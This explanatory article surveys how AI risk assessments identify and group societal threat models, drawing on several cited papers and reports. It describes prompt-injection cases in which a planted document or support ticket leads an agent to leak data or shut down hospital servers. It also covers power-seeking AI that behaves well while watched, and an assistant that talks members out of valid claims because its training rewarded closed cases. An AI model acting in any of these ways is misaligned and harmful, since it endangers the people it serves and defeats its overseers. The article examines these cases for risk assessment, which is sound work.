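# The societal threat surface of advanced AI: which threat models a risk assessment should cover

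## What does "societal threat surface" mean?

The societal threat surface of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of pathways by which AI systems could harm society or the biosphere, directly or indirectly. It includes a criminal using a language model to write fraudulent emails, a power grid failing because its control software misjudged the load, and a gradual fall in the number of people who can do a job without a machine's help. It is sometimes called the "threat landscape". The idea matters mostly for risk assessment, because developers, regulators and outside evaluators all publish judgements on whether an AI system is safe enough, and each judgement covers only some of these pathways. Two assessments of the same model can therefore reach opposite verdicts without contradicting each other, if one covers biological weapons and the other covers the labour market.

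### From the attack surface to society

The nearest older idea is the attack surface in computer security, the set of points where an attacker can get into a system. For a small company, these might be its website's login page, the server ports open to the internet, a form where customers upload files, and staff inboxes. Defenders can list these points, close the ones nobody needs, and monitor the rest.

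Much of the idea of an attack surface does not carry over to a society. Nobody owns a society or controls its edges, and AI systems mostly enter it because hospitals, banks and employers buy them, not by breaking in. An attack surface also presupposes an attacker, but much of the harm that people fear from AI does not require one. If a thousand firms each automate their junior posts for sensible reasons, their trade may have no one to take over when the senior staff retire. Damage can also spread through markets, courts and habits of trust, and appear far from the point of entry. Closing an opening can also hinder useful work, since the knowledge of virology that might help a terrorist also helps students and scientists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason not to rely on restrictions on models alone.

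Their alternative is adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing how far it has spread. They point to British roads, where collisions with pedestrians rose and later fell, and where speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce deaths while cars remained in use. On this view, a risk assessment should cover the condition of the society as well as the model. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability to AI-related risks, its capacity to cope and its capacity to adapt. The same model, released at the same time in two countries, could then pose a different risk in each, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

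### The definition and its two surfaces

The definition comes from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which describes the societal threat landscape as all the routes, direct and indirect, by which AI systems put society and the biosphere at risk. The paper adapts probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that works through the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimates how likely and how bad each would be. The method gained prominence in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core.

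A footnote describes each pathway as running from an outer surface to an inner one. The pathway begins at a feature of an AI system, which may be a capability, a body of knowledge or an "affordance", the paper's word for the tools, access and surroundings that let a system act, such as an internet connection. These features are points on the "outer societal vulnerability surface", where AI first introduces risk. The pathway ends in some part of the life of individuals, society or the biosphere. These endpoints lie on the "inner" surface, where harm reaches society's core vulnerabilities.

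The outer surface resembles an attack surface, except that its points are features of AI systems rather than gaps in a defender's security. The inner surface is closer to a security team's list of the assets it most wants to keep safe. An assessor has to study both surfaces to explain how alarming AI capabilities could lead to the harms people worry about, and who would suffer from them.

The paper appears to use two terms for much the same thing. Its main text defines a "landscape", while its discussion of audits and a table rating assessment methods refer to coverage of the "societal threat surface". Strictly speaking, the pathways run between two surfaces, an outer one where they begin and an inner one where they end, so "threat surface" is best read as a name for the whole set of pathways.

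Wisakanto and colleagues refer readers to a forthcoming paper by Mallah, Wisakanto and Casheekar, *Evaluating the Societal Threat Landscape*, for the full account. The project's web page, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, still listed that paper as forthcoming in a copy from March 2026, and it seems not to have been published by early October. For now, the two surfaces are explained only in a footnote, which doesn't say how an assessor should decide which of a society's vulnerabilities are core ones.

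### Hazards, harms and the steps between them

A hazard is a property, behaviour or use of an AI system that could lead to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives an example involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The hazard is a model with CBRN capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The capability harms nobody by itself and may serve medical research. Chin concedes that the line between a hazard and other contributing causes is partly a matter of judgement.

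Wisakanto and colleagues separate hazards of competence, where a system succeeds at something people do not want, from hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. They expect the larger harms to come from competence. They also distinguish hazards from harms. An AI-induced failure of the power grid still counts as a hazard, and the harm is the disruption that follows from long outages. The distinction matters in practice because a town whose hospital and waterworks have generators can face the same grid failure and suffer much less.

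A risk pathway is the chain of steps from a feature of the system to the final harm. Wisakanto and colleagues divide it into six elements and illustrate them with an AI assistant that answers questions by searching a set of documents.

| Element | What it is | The planted document |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The feature of the system where the pathway starts | The assistant can take in outside documents on its own |
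| Source hazard | What that feature makes possible | Someone slips in a document with misleading data or hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | A state the risk passes through | The assistant processes the document and adds it to its store |
| Propagation operator | The mechanism that carries or enlarges the risk | A routine question later brings the corrupted text back, and the assistant acts on it |
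| Terminal hazard | The last stage before harm | The assistant forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | The part of life where the harm lands | Individuals' privacy and security, through a breach of confidentiality |

Bernardi and colleagues use a coarser chain of five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write deceptive emails aimed at particular employees of an arms manufacturer (use) and gets into the company's files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a state that copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact). This chain starts earlier than the six elements because it includes who develops a system and who gets access to it. It also shows where someone could intervene. The company could make its staff's contact details harder to find, train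 them to spot such emails, or keep some false documents on its servers to make stolen files less reliable.

Risk is how likely a harm is, taken together with how severe it would be. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place both in broad bands, because AI offers too little accident history for precise figures. Their severity scale has six levels. The lowest, "marginal but non-trivial", includes a new scam that criminals use a handful of times to steal about $20 million, and the highest is global catastrophe. For a chain of *n* steps, the likelihood of the whole is the product of the likelihoods of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

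P(pathway) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step *n* | all earlier steps)

If a pathway to harm has four steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the previous steps have happened, the chance of completing the pathway is about 6%. The harm itself may be more likely than that, because other pathways may also lead to it.

### Attacks on AI systems

Security teams have good reason to study the planted document as an attack on an AI system, but for the threat surface it matters only as a step toward societal harm. The attack can succeed completely without harming society if the assistant runs in a test environment with nothing worth stealing. But if the assistant approves payments for a group of hospitals, the same hidden text could lead to unpaid suppliers and cancelled operations. Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and the theft of a model's weights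 (the numbers that make up the trained system) also matter only as steps toward such harm. A developer who reports that a model resists nearly all planted instructions has measured one step in some of the pathways to harm. Many other pathways don't include an attack on the system at all, because the system works as designed and the harm comes from what people do with it, or from how many of them do it at once.

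### Two meanings of "threat model"

In computer security, a threat model specifies an attacker, the attacker's means and the target. Chin avoids the term because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. According to Chin, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose models, similarly adopted "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

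Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use "threat model" differently. *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference entry by Dougherty and Pfau on the Alignment Forum, describes a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. It credits Rohin Shah with the view that a threat model should ideally have two parts. A development model explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work, comes to exist. A risk model explains how AGI leads to existential catastrophe.

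A detailed account of AI risk can still fall short of the two-part standard. *Threat Model Literature Review* discusses a report by Joe Carlsmith that breaks the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims, each conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplies their probabilities to reach about 5% by 2070. The review credits the breakdown with showing where people disagree, but lists the lack of a development model as a weakness. The report does not explain how the dangerous systems came about, which makes it hard to draw concrete research questions from it. The review also suggests that multiplying many claims may push the total too low, since people seldom give any single claim a probability near 100%. Carlsmith treats the figure as a lower bound because other scenarios could break his assumptions and still end badly.

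The review identifies both a development model and a risk model in an argument by Ajeya Cotra. In the development model, one company trains a single AI system through general pretraining followed by human feedback on many kinds of task, while the industry races ahead with only basic precautions. In the risk model, the system becomes a capable planner, learns how its developers train and judge it, behaves well while they are in control, and seeks power once their control weakens. Readers who reject the conclusion can identify which of these assumptions they dispute.

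A security analyst starts with an existing system and works out who might attack it, whereas an alignment researcher usually starts with a system nobody has built yet and treats the system itself as the source of danger. Neither approach fits the case where a thousand firms automate their junior posts, because there is no attacker and no rogue machine. A risk assessment that has to cover all three cases needs to define a threat model more broadly, as an account of one way harm could come about, including who or what causes it, by what steps, and who or what suffers. Bernardi and colleagues give a similar definition, a model of one possible causal pathway, and their worked examples include both terrorist attacks on infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers.

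### Why a list of harms is not enough

Suppose a company sells a telephone agent that can hold a natural conversation, copy a voice from a short recording and place thousands of calls at once. A criminal group rents it to call people in their children's voices and ask for money, and several thousand people pay. Banks stop accepting instructions by phone, and newspapers advise readers to hang up on any caller they cannot verify. When a river rises the following spring, the county's automated system calls 40,000 households to order them to evacuate. A fifth of them assume the call is another scam, and some people who would otherwise have left drown.

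The agent's features lie on the outer surface and the deaths on the inner one. The criminals did not target the people who drowned. Every step can be disputed. For example, the county might also use sirens, or trust in phone calls might recover by the spring. An assessor can look for evidence on each point, for instance by testing the agent's safeguards against voice copying or asking the county about its sirens.

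The word "fraud" on a list allows none of this. It covers the invented case, but also planted text that steers a shopping assistant towards fake shops, and a sales agent that learns to mislead buyers because its training rewarded closed deals. The last case involves no criminal. Each case needs a different test and remedy, and a tick beside "fraud" does not show which one an assessor examined.

"Job loss" is vaguer still, since it can be the end of a pathway or a point in the middle. Chin uses mass unemployment from automation as an example of a first-order effect, with political instability as a possible second-order one. Bernardi and colleagues note that workers who lose their jobs to AI could in principle receive compensation worth more than their old wages, which would leave them financially better off despite the initial harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fraud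 and labour market effects among those already occurring, but it organises its chapter on risks by mechanism, under misuse, malfunction and the effects of widespread deployment. It warns that these categories overlap and are not exhaustive.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the threat surface that a document, test or assessment examines, measured against a stated list. The project page for Wisakanto and colleagues' framework suggests the number of threat models as one measure. That number depends on how the list divides threats into entries. If a list has ten entries, five of them variants of a biological attack, and an assessment examines only those five, its coverage is 50%. If the list combined the variants into one entry, the same assessment would cover one entry in six, or 17%.

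Wisakanto and colleagues hold that no one can enumerate every way AI could cause harm, so a coverage figure can only measure the share of someone's list that an assessment covers, and it means very little without that list. The figure also doesn't show how well anyone examined each entry. An assessor with limited time can examine a few threat models in depth or many briefly. The paper favors breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

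## How are threat models found?

Assessors can find threat models by copying entries from published lists, by starting from an AI system and asking what it could lead to, or by starting from a harm and asking what could cause it. They can also study how people and machines control one another, question experts, and read reports of past accidents. Each method reveals threats that the others tend to miss, so the choice of method shapes the list.

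### Borrowing from published lists

The quickest way to start is to pool what others have written, as researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did on a large scale in the AI Risk Repository. Narrower catalogues give more detail. For example, ATT&CK, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes the tactics that attackers use against computer networks. An assessor can take an entry such as "phishing" and ask how a language model would change it. Wisakanto and colleagues use this method to identify the threat of fraudulent emails that a model tailors to each recipient using its knowledge of psychology.

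Pooling existing lists finds well-known threats quickly and gives people from different fields a shared vocabulary. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett recommend taxonomies for this purpose, but warn that taxonomies take a long time to build and can look complete when there is little data to show that they are. A pooled list also misses any threat that all its sources miss. If twelve lists include the same threat because each copied it from the one before, the repetition is little evidence of how serious the threat is.

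An entry on a list still has to be developed into a threat model. Malcolm Murray and colleagues describe one method, which is to sort possible attacks by attacker, target and means, and then pick representative combinations to develop. Four kinds of attacker, five kinds of target and six means of attack would give 120 combinations, including some that few people would think of unprompted, such as a disgruntled employee attacking a small water company. However, sorting threats this way leaves out harms that have no attacker.

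### Working forward from the system

Engineers have long started with a machine and asked how it could go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis, they divide a system into parts and ask how each could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study, they apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to quantities such as pressure or flow, so "more pressure" might lead them to consider a burst pipe. The structured what-if technique is a looser version in which a group works through prompts about things like timing or amount.

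Ziosi and colleagues warn that these methods are harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because engineers developed them for bounded and predictable systems. A power grid divides into generators, lines and breakers whose failure rates engineers know or can model. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern neural network does not divide in this way. Their alternative, aspect-oriented hazard analysis, divides the system's features and surroundings instead of its components. Assessors go through these "aspects" one at a time and ask what harm each could lead to.

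The aspects fall into four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge (such as biology or human psychology), affordances, and impact domains, which are the parts of life where harm occurs. Pathways to harm start in the first three categories and end in the fourth.

A taxonomy with five levels divides these categories further:

1. The four aspect categories.
2. Aspect groups, the main subdivisions of each category.
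3. Individual aspects, such as "Societal Infrastructure & Institutions" among the impact domains.
4. Clusters of related hazards.
5. Single hazards, such as a critical failure of the power grid that AI brings about.

The upper three levels are meant to give broad coverage of any AI system. The lower two contain only examples, and assessors have to add hazards that suit the system they are assessing. They can take these from catalogues like ATT&CK, studies of sectors such as finance, incident records, or their own ideas and those of outside experts. The categories overlap on purpose, since someone is more likely to notice a hazard that fits in two places.

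### One aspect, three threat models

Suppose a health insurer gives its four million members an AI assistant that explains their cover, takes their claims and remembers earlier conversations. The assessors are working through the taxonomy and have reached psychology and cognitive science, which comes under domain knowledge.

The assessors begin with bottleneck analysis. They imagine the assistant's knowledge of psychology at the highest level it could plausibly reach in this system and hold everything else about the assistant fixed. A little psychology lets the assistant notice that a member is upset. With more, it could predict which wording would make that member give up a claim. The assessors want to find the level at which a new kind of harm becomes possible, because a test or safeguard would be most useful there.

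Assessors can also treat an impact domain as the bottleneck. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of "collective epistemics", roughly how a society works out what is true. If collective epistemics weakened, existing AI systems could manipulate people on a large scale.

Next, the assessors consider hazards of competence and incompetence separately. A criminal with a stolen employee login could use an assistant that is good at psychology to write to members about their illnesses and ask them for money. The assistant could also talk sick people out of valid claims without being told to, if its training rewarded closed cases. An assistant that is bad at psychology could miss a member's hints that he is thinking of suicide and send him a form about cover for therapy. Standard tests are better at catching hazards of incompetence, because testers can check a system against what it should do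 more easily than they can foresee every harmful thing it might do well.

The assessors then look at how pairs of aspects interact. Knowledge of psychology gives the assistant general persuasion techniques, and memory of past conversations gives it facts about a member. With both, it can pressure her by bringing up the fear she mentioned in March. If it also has access to the claims system, it can withdraw her claim as soon as she gives in.

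Lastly, they ask how each harm could spread or grow. Wisakanto and colleagues call the mechanisms "propagation operators" and list them by category for assessors. One of their examples starts with an AI system whose diagnoses are biased against a group of patients (skew). Small harms add up as more people use the system (accrual), and other healthcare providers adopt similar models with the same bias (correlation). Medical practice then adapts to rely on these systems (entrainment), and the health of whole communities suffers.

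Applied to the insurer's assistant, the steps yield three threat models:

| Threat model | Who or what causes it | How the harm spreads | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored fraud | A criminal with a stolen employee login | The assistant writes personal messages to thousands of members (targeted misuse) | Members who pay, and members who later ignore genuine messages |
| Abandoned claims | Training that rewards closed cases | Valid claims disappear one at a time (accrual), and doctors stop proposing treatments that patients rarely get funded (entrainment) | Sick members, and later other patients with the same illnesses |
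| Missed distress | An assistant that misreads indirect language | It misses more signs in people writing in a second language (skew), and other insurers buy the same model (correlation) | Members in crisis, mostly from a few communities |

Testing whether the assistant answers questions about cover correctly would reveal none of the three. The second involves no attacker or malfunction, and people would be unlikely to look for it under "fraud" or "cybersecurity" on a published list.

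Assessors can also produce variants by swapping operators. In a second example from Wisakanto and colleagues, careless developers use an AI system to write code, and self-replicating scripts then exploit further weaknesses. The same flaws end up across critical infrastructure, the police and other outsiders cannot see what is happening, and coordinated attacks eventually cause economic damage. Replacing the careless developers with a hostile state would produce a different threat model, which would require different safeguards.

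The operators help people think of steps but don't provide evidence that a step would occur. For most societal steps, the method relies on structured expert judgement, supported where possible by historical comparisons or social science. In the insurer's case, someone would still have to find out whether doctors stop proposing treatments that patients struggle to get funded.

### Why assessors have to sample

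There are too many possible pathways for an assessor to examine each one. Suppose a taxonomy had 40 aspects where a pathway could start and 20 where it could end. That would give 800 combinations, and an assessor who spent half a day on each would need 400 working days. If any two starting aspects could act together, there would be 780 pairs and 15,600 combinations of a pair with an endpoint. If each of the original 800 combinations had two steps in between, and any of ten operators could act at each step, there would be 80,000 variants. For interactions among three or more aspects, Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to collect known and imagined cases instead of working through every combination.

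Assessors therefore use the taxonomy to guide sampling. They look at each part of it and develop the pathways that seem most serious, based at first on a rough sense of how severe the harm could be, informed by comparable cases and prominent threat models. This brings back some of the bias the method is supposed to reduce, because a harm that looks mild at first, or that nobody has written about, may never get a full analysis. Assessors could easily drop the abandoned claims at this stage, since each one is small.

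How much an assessment finds also depends on how deep the assessors choose to go. The shallowest versions of the method stop at aspect groups, while deeper ones examine individual aspects, interactions and operators. The method has no fixed rule for when an aspect has been sampled enough, but assessors must write down why they stopped before they move on. Because they choose the sample by judgement rather than at random, they can't reliably estimate how many threats they missed from the number they found.

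There is still little evidence that this method finds more than other methods do. Specialists in high-consequence risk who reviewed it praised the way it breaks scenarios into steps and its use of both forward and backward reasoning. The 2025 paper describes the tool, a spreadsheet, as an early version in initial user testing, and leaves to future studies how well it covers hazards and how consistently different assessors use it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call the approach robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote that paper.

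### Working backward from the harm

Assessors can also begin with a bad outcome and look for its causes. In a fishbone diagram, they write the outcome at the head of a fish and draw the possible causes as its bones. For an outcome such as a city's emergency line going unanswered for a day, the bones might include the AI system that sorts the calls, staffing, the telephone network and a supplier's faulty update.

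A fault tree extends the same idea by showing which combinations of failures would cause the event. The emergency line might fail if the telephone network goes down, *or* if the AI system fails *and* nobody on duty knows how to sort calls by hand. Each of these is a minimal set of failures sufficient to cause the event. The city could prevent the second combination by training its staff, without changing the AI system. Working backward often reveals such conditions, which an assessor who studies only the model would miss.

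Working backward also provides a check on forward analysis. Wisakanto and colleagues trace mass manipulation back to detailed psychological modelling, and from there to reasoning skill and knowledge of human behaviour. If an assessor working forward had looked at both features and found no route to manipulation, the backward chain would reveal the route they missed.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett consider the fishbone method useful when uncertainty is high but poorly suited to non-linear interactions such as competitive dynamics. If two AI companies each cut a month from their safety testing because the other has done so, each company's haste is both a cause and a result of the other's. A fishbone diagram cannot show this feedback because all its causes point towards a single outcome. An assessor could label a bone "competitive pressure", but this would not show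 that the pressure grows with each release, or that one company might be unable to end the race by slowing down alone.

Some more complex diagrams have the same weakness. A standard Bayesian network, which links variables whose probabilities depend on one another, cannot contain a loop of arrows. Jackson and colleagues suggest that modellers could build feedback into a model in other ways, or simulate many actors who respond to each other. Both options add uncertain numbers to the analysis.

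Backward analysis also misses any harm that nobody thinks to start from. One remedy is to ask more people what they stand to lose. Ziosi and colleagues note that IEEE 7010-2020, a standard on how AI systems affect well-being, lists taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as stakeholders in its example of self-driving cars, along with drivers and pedestrians. A wheelchair user might raise the possibility of a car stopping where she cannot get out, which an engineer focused on collisions might never consider. But Ziosi and colleagues also find that methods for systematically involving such people remain limited or underused.

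### Unsafe interactions between people and machines

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for ways this could happen by treating safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing which people and machines give instructions, what they control, and what information they get back.

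For each instruction, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe. Someone may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let it run too long or stop it too soon. The analysts then ask why a sensible person or a working machine might do any of these.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to propose drug doses, which a nurse approves before a pump delivers them. The system calculates each dose from the weight staff recorded when the patient arrived. One patient loses twelve kilograms over two months, and the nurse approves a dose that is now too high. She assumes the system has his current weight, while its designers assumed nurses would notice an outdated weight. A test of the AI system would show that its arithmetic was correct, and a review of the nurse's work might show that she followed the procedure. An analyst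 who traced the flow of information would see that her screen shows the dose but not the weight used to calculate it.

STPA is particularly useful where the main safeguard is a person who approves what a machine proposes, because it makes analysts ask what that person can see and change. It is less helpful when there are few control relationships to diagram. If a thousand firms automate their junior posts, the next generation of senior staff is lost without anyone having ordered it. Analysts could add a labour ministry to the diagram, but only if they already suspected the problem. The diagram also leaves out criminals unless analysts add them.

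### Pre-mortems and expert judgement

In a pre-mortem, participants imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise to bring out doubts that team members might otherwise keep to themselves. Because everyone accepts the failure as a premise, nobody has to argue that it is likely or worry about seeming disloyal.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University's Kennedy School, examined AI-enabled terrorism in a 2026 pre-mortem. The method suits this subject because participants can assume the attack happened and leave out how the attackers carried it out. They can concentrate on the warnings that officials ignored, the agency that thought another agency was responsible, or the untested safeguard that everyone trusted. Each of these becomes a step in a threat model that an institution could change before an attack.

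Pre-mortems are good at finding organisational failures, which tests of a model seldom reveal. But people imagine sudden disasters more easily than slow declines, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. A facilitator can partly correct for this by asking participants to imagine a slow decline, for example that by 2040 no accountant under 45 can carry out an audit without an AI system.

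Assessors can also question experts directly. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, computer security, risk modelling and governance. The participants discussed experts mainly as a source of probabilities, but much of what they said also applies to finding threats. Few people know both a field such as biosecurity and the current state of AI, and the participants thought that meaningful estimates require both. General forecasters can sometimes compete with specialists, but it is unclear whether they can do so on very technical questions, such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

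Having people work alone before they compare notes can limit the influence of a confident speaker. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the Delphi technique for this purpose. Assessors make separate estimates, examine the reasons for any large differences, and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion. The comparison can also reveal a pathway that only one assessor had considered, but it cannot reveal a threat that none of them had considered, which is a strong reason to choose assessors from different fields.

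A cheaper option is to ask language models to answer as experts would. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using them to help think up hazards, provided that people select from the results. Some of the workshop's participants doubted that such answers had been validated well enough, but many wanted to explore the idea because human experts are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues cite research which found that language models were biased towards situations well represented in their training data. A model with this bias would tend to suggest the threats that people already discuss most. Using AI systems to judge the dangers of similar AI systems is also circular, and this problem could get worse as models become better at detecting when someone is evaluating them.

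### Learning from incidents

Assessors can use records of real incidents to start a threat model, or to check whether an existing model would have predicted past events. Incidents provide details that assessors might not imagine, such as which safeguard failed first, how long it took anyone to notice, and who was harmed. Public collections include the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

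The records give a distorted picture of how common different harms are. Ziosi and colleagues note that many databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may favour incidents that attracted attention over the most likely or most severe ones. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to enter such a database than a benefits system that wrongly rejects a few hundred people, most of whom never learn that an AI system was involved. Workshop participants also worried that developers highlight their successes and leave out their failures.

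Researchers may learn little about AI's role even from a well-documented incident. According to Jackson and colleagues, the usual public trackers of software vulnerabilities don't typically record AI's contribution, even where other sources confirm it. AI's role will get harder to determine as AI becomes part of ordinary work. If nearly every attacker uses a language model for something, researchers will have few recent attacks without AI for comparison, and may have to recruit people for experiments to measure the difference AI makes.

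The most serious limitation of incident records is that they cover only what has already happened. The catastrophes that many assessments are meant to prevent have not occurred, and Jackson and colleagues find that near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can check a model of catastrophic loss of control against past events the way an insurer can check a flood model against decades of flood records. Waiting for such records would defeat the model's purpose, which is to help prevent the catastrophe.

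### What researchers have not settled

Ziosi and colleagues set out five open problems in identifying risks, and they think the causes vary. One problem is that developers' published safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and pay less systematic attention to the tools, settings and people around them. They see this as a failure to apply ideas that the field already accepts. For example, an assessor can already include a model's internet access.

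Two other problems lie in the methods themselves. Existing techniques handle complex interactions and unknown risks poorly, and they offer no reliable way to find events that have never happened before. The authors also find a lack of consensus on how to judge whether safeguards work, which is the fourth problem. Many safeguards for advanced AI are too new to have a record in real use, so an assessor who rules out a pathway because a filter blocks it may be relying on a filter that has only worked in tests. The fifth problem is that developers often assess a model early in its life, but many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products.

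The September paper by Jackson and colleagues has a narrower scope. It covers catastrophic misuse in computer security and CBRN and part of the problem of loss of control, but not job losses or biased decisions. Even within these limits, the authors find no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Computer security has ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attackers' steps, but the catalogue's coverage is partial. The authors know of no equivalent for CBRN, harmful manipulation or loss of control, and loss of control also lacks historical cases to learn from.

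Threat models can also go out of date quickly. Most of the models discussed at the workshop describe one likely attack against one assumed set of defences, but real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Assessors could revise their models often, but participants feared the field has too few resources to keep up.

For these reasons, the workshop's participants suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk. If an assessor examines six ways an AI system could help someone carry out a cyberattack, the combined risk from those six leaves out every pathway that nobody thought of. A company can still use the result to decide which of the six to block first, but a regulator cannot use it to confirm that the total risk is below some limit, however carefully the assessor estimated each of the six.

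## How are threat models grouped, and what does each grouping hide?

Assessors usually sort threat models into groups to divide the work and to see which areas have few models. A taxonomy sorts them by a stated rule, such as who intended the harm or which part of society suffers it. Any such rule discards information, because two threats in the same group can differ in every other way. An assessor who works only from the groups may therefore test the wrong thing or miss a threat.

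In a hypothetical case, a contractor installs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to maintain a hospital's computer network. To avoid a week of paperwork, he gives it control of every server, including those that hold patient records and laboratory results. An outsider hides instructions in a support ticket, and the agent follows them and shuts the servers down. Ambulances divert to a hospital forty minutes away, and a woman who has had a stroke arrives too late for treatment. Carelessness, malice and a technical weakness all contributed, so the case is hard to classify by a single cause.

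### Sorting by how the harm comes about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides its three groups into eight topics. Malicious use covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, which the report defines as the results of widespread deployment, cover the labour market and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

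Each group sorts threats by a different criterion. Malicious use depends on someone's intent, malfunction on whether the system works, and systemic risk on how widely people use it. A threat can therefore fit several groups or none. For example, an employer who uses an accurate AI system to time warehouse workers' toilet breaks may fit none of them, because the employer may mean no harm, the system works, and one warehouse is not widespread deployment.

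The malfunction group also encourages readers to equate safety with reliability. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a system-safety response to the report's previous edition, points out that the two are related but different. The insurer's assistant could reliably talk sick people out of valid claims, and a test that counted its errors might still give it a high score.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, start from the remedy instead. Their paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm, and it groups pathways that similar safeguards could block. Since the safeguards depend largely on which actor, if any, has bad intent, the groups do too:

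- Misuse, where a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes, where a short run of outputs causes harm that the system did not know would follow. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
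- Structural risks, where harm arises from the interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system would not have prevented it.

"Knowingly" here covers any harm that stems from the system or its training and that the system could in principle have predicted. A lending system with a learned bias against a minority therefore counts as misaligned, even though it has no plan to hurt anyone. A joke about death told to someone at a funeral counts as a mistake if nobody had told the system where the person was.

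Sorting by remedy works well for misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. Against misalignment, it tries to train the system to do what people intend, and limits the damage the system can do if the training fails. Sorting by remedy works less well for structural risks, which often need a separate approach for each risk, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper does not cover structural risks or mistakes. They expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They also say that the four areas overlap and don't cover every risk.

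One gap in these definitions is harm that the developer intends. Misuse, misalignment and mistakes all involve harm the developer did not intend, and structural risks involve harm that no one intended. If a company builds a system to deceive voters and the system does so, the case fits none of the four categories. A regulator would want such a case on its list, even though a developer may have little reason to plan against itself.

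### Sorting by who is responsible

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort societal-scale risks by asking whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. The people considered include the creators of the technology. The questions form a decision tree modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use. If the branches at each fork cover every possibility, so do the endpoints.

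Chin lists the tree's six endpoints as diffusion of responsibility, "bigger than expected", "worse than expected", wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. The last five depend on what the technology's creators intended and how well it serves those intentions. Diffusion of responsibility covers cases where no single institution is mainly responsible, and Critch and Russell describe it as a hedge in case the other five miss something.

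Their real example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading algorithms from several companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. The crash is hard to place in a scheme that sorts threats into malicious users and broken machines, since each algorithm could have been doing what its owner wanted. It also fits awkwardly in the structural group of Shah and colleagues, who describe the causes of structural risks as lasting long enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to respond. The crash meets that condition only if we include the years in which firms adopted automated trading.

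A taxonomy can cover every risk without being useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They judge a taxonomy by whether it reveals new risks or suggests useful interventions. Diffusion of responsibility does well at revealing risks but less well at suggesting interventions, because it groups very different problems together. It includes both the flash crash and an invented story in which employers reject people whom an algorithm expects to be arrested, some of those people turn to theft, and their arrests confirm the prediction. Halting trade after a sudden fall in prices might stop a crash, but nothing similar would break the hiring cycle.

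### Sorting by where the harm lands

Grouping risks by who or what causes them is little help to an official who wants to know what AI might do to elections or jobs. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) mostly groups them by the part of life they affect. It draws 13 categories from 86 documents, selected from 1,781 found in academic databases: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare.

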